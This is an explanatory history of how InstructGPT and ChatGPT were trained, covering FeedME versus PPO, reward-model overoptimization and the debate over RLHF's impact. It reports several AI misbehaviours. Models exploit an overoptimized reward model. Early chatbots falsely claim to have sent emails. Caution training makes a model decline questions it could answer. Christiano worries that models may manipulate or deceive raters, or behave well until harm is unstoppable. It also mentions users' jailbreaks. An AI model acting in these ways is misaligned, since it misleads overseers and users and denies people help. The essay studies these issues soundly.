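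Those figures leave out the researchers, the labelers and the failed runs. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written after ChatGPT's release, Leike made a rough guess that InstructGPT's full development cost 5% to 20% as much as GPT-3's. Development took about nine months, but a similar model would have taken three by the time he wrote. He also proposed measuring the tax on performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If an aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%. By that standard, InstructGPT's tax was negative for most customers, who would probably have preferred it even if OpenAI had used much more computation on GPT-3's answers.

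### The case for aligning existing models first

Ouyang and colleagues present their results as an argument for aligning existing models on real customers' requests, whereas much earlier alignment research was theoretical or used toy problems. This approach, they argue, quickly shows which techniques work and forces researchers to keep pace with AI progress. RLHF was also a component of several proposals for supervising systems more capable than people, so practice with it might be useful later.

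"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" adds that alignment was cost-effective, since feedback had improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size for the purposes of OpenAI's customers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that "the safer, more aligned models" were doing much better in the market. Commercial success is an advantage for a safety technique because companies will adopt it without being forced to. It is also why critics later counted the same work as a contribution to capabilities.

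The evidence for generalization is weaker. People cannot supervise everything a model does, so it matters whether a model follows kinds of instructions it rarely saw in training. InstructGPT could often answer questions about computer code and write in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. But the researchers give only selected examples, not measurements. Given a Swedish prompt for a story about a frog in ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote mostly in English but sometimes used the Swedish word for frog, "groda."

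The main objection to this approach, which the paper concedes, is that it does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Judging an advertisement or a list of book recommendations does not test whether people can supervise work they don't understand. The book summaries and critiques were better evidence on that question, and their results were less encouraging.

### How far to trust the reward model

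The 2020 project had already shown that training too hard against a reward model produces very poor output. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect seven months after the InstructGPT paper.

Asking people to judge enough outputs would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of labelers. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller reward model. As optimization continued, the outputs' scores from the 6-billion-parameter model rose at first and then fell, even as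 their scores from the smaller reward model kept rising.

The curves followed simple formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the language model and its starting point. In best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, the true score was

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ the damage from over-optimization (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty). With made-up values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the true score peaks at $d=2$ and is back where it started at $d=4$. For reinforcement learning, the formula was $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted what would happen with up to 60,000.

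Overoptimization was less severe with larger reward models and with more data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model any faster, but the researchers tried only two sizes. At any given distance from the starting point, the KL penalty did not improve the true score and had the same effect as stopping the training earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their settings. The finding is consistent with the poor ratings that InstructGPT got without a penalty if the penalty mainly kept a run of fixed length from going too far.

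They also point out that the experiment measured how far a reward model departs from its labels, but could not measure whether those labels matched what people want. The stand-in had learned from the same labelers, so if those labelers rewarded needless hedging, it presumably did too.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives InstructGPT's three steps as the standard pipeline, though developers now repeat them and may use AI judges as well as people. *WildTrace* (2026) describes typical recipes as a mix of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, often with a simpler algorithm than PPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers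 often skip training on preferences for reasoning and agent tasks whose results a program can check.

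## From InstructGPT to ChatGPT, 2022

When OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API on 27 January 2022, it called this the first use of its alignment research in a product. The announcement described the full training method, which used demonstrations, comparisons, a reward model and PPO. A footnote said that the models available to customers used a "similar but slightly different training method," which OpenAI promised to explain later. Few people outside OpenAI seem to have noticed the footnote, but the difference affects how much credit RLHF deserves.

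### The models customers used

OpenAI explained this that autumn in an index of its models for researchers. It had trained the January default, text-davinci-001, and its successor, text-davinci-002, with a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers rated 7 out of 7. It used PPO only for text-davinci-003, which came out two days before ChatGPT.

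Suppose labelers rate four answers to a prompt 7, 6, 4 and 2. FeedME trains the model to imitate the first answer and discards the rest. PPO also uses the bad answers, by making them less likely, and trains on new answers as the model generates them. PPO can therefore make a model better than the best examples in its dataset, but it can also push the model toward answers the reward model overrates. FeedME carries less of that risk because its examples are fixed during training.

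| Model | Available from | Base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | GPT-3 | Demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | January 2022 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Reward model and PPO |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Dialogues, then reward model and PPO |

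GPT-3.5, a stronger successor to GPT-3, finished training in early 2022. OpenAI did not publish the name until the index appeared, so people who found text-davinci-002 much better than earlier models did not know that the base model had changed as well.

Many outside researchers had assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. One of them studied its tendency to settle on the same few answers, known as mode collapse, and put RLHF in the title of the write-up. The researcher discussed the behavior with dozens of people for months, and nobody objected. A later forum post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, called the episode a definitive case of lying. A commenter answered that OpenAI had never explicitly said the deployed model was the one in the paper, though it was easy to believe so and the company did little to correct the belief. Given the footnote, "lied" is too strong, but OpenAI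 left a false impression uncorrected for about ten months.

For most of 2022, OpenAI was selling models trained on demonstrations and human ratings, without a PPO stage of their own. When someone asked Leike which models had written the top-rated outputs, he replied that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been trained with PPO, FeedME passed on part of what they had learned.

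The cleanest public comparison of PPO and FeedME is between text-davinci-003, trained with PPO, and text-davinci-002, trained with FeedME, which share a base model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested both on sorting 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the PPO model got 87.2% right and the FeedME model 91.6%. Without examples, the PPO model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the FeedME model's, and about as good as the FeedME model's with examples. The PPO model could also write rhyming verse, which the FeedME model mostly failed to do. When asked for a one-sentence summary, the PPO model averaged 42 words and the FeedME model 23.

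Scale AI had supplied the human feedback for the new model, so it had a reason to present the model favorably, but the result with worked examples is unfavorable. On this task, PPO mainly saved users the trouble of writing a good prompt. That is very useful in a product for the public, but much less useful to a developer who already has a working prompt.

### From web browsing to chat

ChatGPT grew out of a different project, WebGPT, which Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2021. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a text-only web browser. It could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations before writing an answer with references. Labelers demonstrated the task and later compared pairs of answers. The best version, trained without reinforcement learning, wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that a reward model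 scored highest. On questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum, people preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the forum's top-voted answers 69% of the time.

Schulman told Patel that question answering belongs in a chat because people have follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs to ask what they meant. He saw Google's earlier chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, as suited to fun, such as playing a character, and not to jobs like reorganizing someone's code. His team built its assistant on GPT-3.5 and quickly found that it was good at helping with code. The assistant could also browse the web, but the team later put less emphasis on browsing because the model already knew so much.

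The team let friends and family use the assistant for a while and considered releasing it. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was still instruction following, because those models were the ones in production. The first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 were therefore instruction models. They were occasionally amazing, but they also made things up and sometimes produced what Schulman called "pretty unhinged outputs." In the excitement, people briefly forgot about chat. Schulman's team kept working on it and eventually mixed the instruction and chat data to combine the strengths of both.

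The two lines of work shared people as well as data. Ten of the twenty InstructGPT authors, including Leike and Lowe, appear in ChatGPT's acknowledgments, which list Schulman first.

### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) said in ChatGPT's launch post that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and could draw on suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had rewritten as dialogue. To collect comparisons, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then trained reward models on the rankings, used them to fine-tune the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several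 times.

Schulman thought the chat format made the data better. He told Patel that labelers for the instruction models had to judge how well a model completed a text in a nice or helpful way, a task that was confusing for both the people and the model. With chat, people already had an idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so their judgments gave the model a more coherent personality, and sensible behavior was easier to get.

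The model also picked up some habits from very little data. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, because they were playing the part of an assistant who could do such things. The team added some examples in which the model explained that it couldn't do something. Schulman remembered about 30, and said they were enough for the model to disclaim many other abilities that the examples did not mention. This is a recollection, not a published experiment, but it fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model has already learned.

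Made-up facts were harder to fix. OpenAI gave three reasons: reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check against, training for more caution made the model decline questions it could answer, and demonstrations reflected the trainer's knowledge rather than the model's. When a trainer writes down an answer they know, a model without that knowledge learns to produce something that looks similar. OpenAI also attributed the model's wordiness to trainers' preference for long answers and to over-optimization, both of which had appeared in the summarization work.

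ChatGPT reduced some of InstructGPT's known faults, at least in the examples OpenAI chose. Asked about Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. ChatGPT also refused many harmful requests, a behavior the InstructGPT researchers had left for later. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an MIT Technology Review interview, Leike said that no one had explicitly put in the stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", and that it came out of training because raters ranked it highly.

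### The release

OpenAI offered ChatGPT free as a "research preview." Schulman told Heaven that its raw capabilities, as measured by standard benchmarks, did not differ substantially from those of earlier models, but that it was more accessible and usable. Leike agreed that it was not fundamentally more capable, and noted that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. He thought the difference was that it did more of what people wanted. Asked why it had gone viral, he said, "we don't understand." Liam Fedus, another of its makers, said that the conversational data had made a big difference.

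The safety preparations followed from this view. OpenAI's staff and outside groups tried to break the model, and the company gave trusted users early access. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the company did not see ChatGPT as a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5 was already public. According to Schulman, limited evaluations suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safe than other models, so the company went ahead with the release. The comparison was sensible for a model with a similar audience, but it did not account for tens of millions of users, who soon found jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals.

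Confidence in ChatGPT was limited before its launch. On OpenAI's podcast in July 2025, chief research officer Mark Chen recalled that Sutskever had asked it ten hard questions the night before the launch and found only about half the answers acceptable. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the same program that the planned name had been "Chat with GPT-3.5."

### How much RLHF changed

Two months after the launch, Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to judge a model's actions and train it toward the ones they judge good. He expected basic RLHF to run into trouble eventually, because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a model might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought the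 approach would need too much human labor, so they took no interest in those problems. He wanted to get them working on the problems by showing that the approach worked. Proposals such as recursive reward modeling also need the same methods.

Christiano thought RLHF had sped up AI progress only slightly. It was "just not that important to the bottom line," since imitation worked nearly as well, and other people would have developed it once it mattered commercially. He also argued that keeping AI less useful would lead people to underestimate it, making progress more abrupt once they realized their mistake. In a footnote added much later, he made a wild guess that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

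Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on the essay that he was very confused by this. He said ChatGPT had just set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and "approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF." He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. He did not think somebody else would have done it anyway, because the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built an RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which was largely the same people. He had been warning for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models, and he recalled Christiano doubting that the effect would be large.

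Christiano replied that PPO had made only a modest difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. He argued that ChatGPT had taken off because it talked directly to the public, was easy to reach, and showed people progress they had missed since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that public awareness would have caught up by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also said that Schulman's team had moved to language models because GPT-3 worked so well, and would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka countered that Schulman cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was speeding up commercialization. Christiano doubted it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

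Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about investment than it seemed. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. Both also guessed, with little evidence, how long powerful AI would have been delayed if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Christiano's guess was one to four weeks. Habryka's was 8 to 16, because he expected more of the money to go directly into building general AI and gave some weight to the possibility of a much worse race. Since he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, his figures imply that RLHF itself sped up powerful AI by at least four to eight weeks, while Christiano's would imply far less.

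The history of the deployed models contradicts Habryka's opening premise. PPO was only one of the changes between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which also included a better base model, FeedME, dialogue data and a free website. One commenter, who had worked with the API most days for a year, saw the big jump in quality at text-davinci-002, which had no PPO stage. That model also used the new base model, so the jump can't be attributed to FeedME alone. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002's dialogue unimpressive and noticed the improvement in ChatGPT on its first day.

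The text-davinci-002 model was available for eight months without causing a sensation, but it lacked both the chat interface and PPO, and the absence of either could explain its obscurity. A chatbot with only supervised training, built on the same base model and offered on the same free website, would show which one made the difference, but OpenAI did not release one.

Habryka thought he might have found a substitute in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, that became notorious for hostile replies. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka wrote that, if so, RLHF was the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. He expected Microsoft to need RLHF to fix the chatbot, though he allowed that more supervised training might be enough. Another commenter answered that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly,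 since it repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not. The chatbot also ran on a newer base model and could search the web, so the comparison proves little. A commenter made a better point, guessing that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones. Tests of average quality, such as Scale's, would miss most of that benefit, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot.

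Schulman told Patel in 2024 that one round of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on human-written answers would not have been enough for outsiders to make ChatGPT, because a model has trouble matching text it would not have produced itself. He said several rounds in which people edited the model's outputs could have come pretty close. Text-davinci-003 in a chat interface could have too, although it was less accurate about facts and about its own limits. By his account, PPO was replaceable, as Christiano said, but plain imitation of good dialogues probably was not an adequate replacement.

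Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as RLHF. If it means PPO against a reward model, it affected OpenAI's products before November 2022 at most indirectly, and it had some effect on ChatGPT, though probably a modest one. If it means any training on people's judgments of a model's outputs, FeedME also counts, and the effect was large. The broader definition is fairer for assigning responsibility, because OpenAI's alignment researchers developed the labeling practices and collected the ratings that both methods used.

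Some critics in the same discussion objected to RLHF on safety grounds, arguing that it distorts what a model has learned about the world in unpredictable ways, and they cited mode collapse. Christiano replied that almost all the differences they described came from supervised fine-tuning. The mode collapse seen in text-davinci-002, which was trained with FeedME rather than RLHF, supports him, unless the model picked it up from RLHF models' outputs. Christiano accepted a more basic worry, that a model trained for approval will try to get high ratings by any means that work, including manipulating its raters. He considered it an open empirical question how likely a model was to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures.

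The objection Christiano found most compelling was that he could have waited to work on RLHF. He had expected debate between models and task splitting to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he was off by about two orders of magnitude. The book project's trouble with higher-level summaries is consistent with this. He claimed that the main benefit of doing RLHF early was a head start on the harder methods, but for several years the models were too weak for those methods to work well.

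In July 2023 OpenAI put Leike and Sutskever in charge of a new Superalignment team, which aimed to learn how to control superhuman AI within four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time when he resigned in May 2024, saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He went to Anthropic, where he co-leads the Alignment Science team, according to *Jan Leike*, a profile by the research training program MATS. Schulman left for Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment, and left Anthropic early the next year. By September 2026 he was chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, according to *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).
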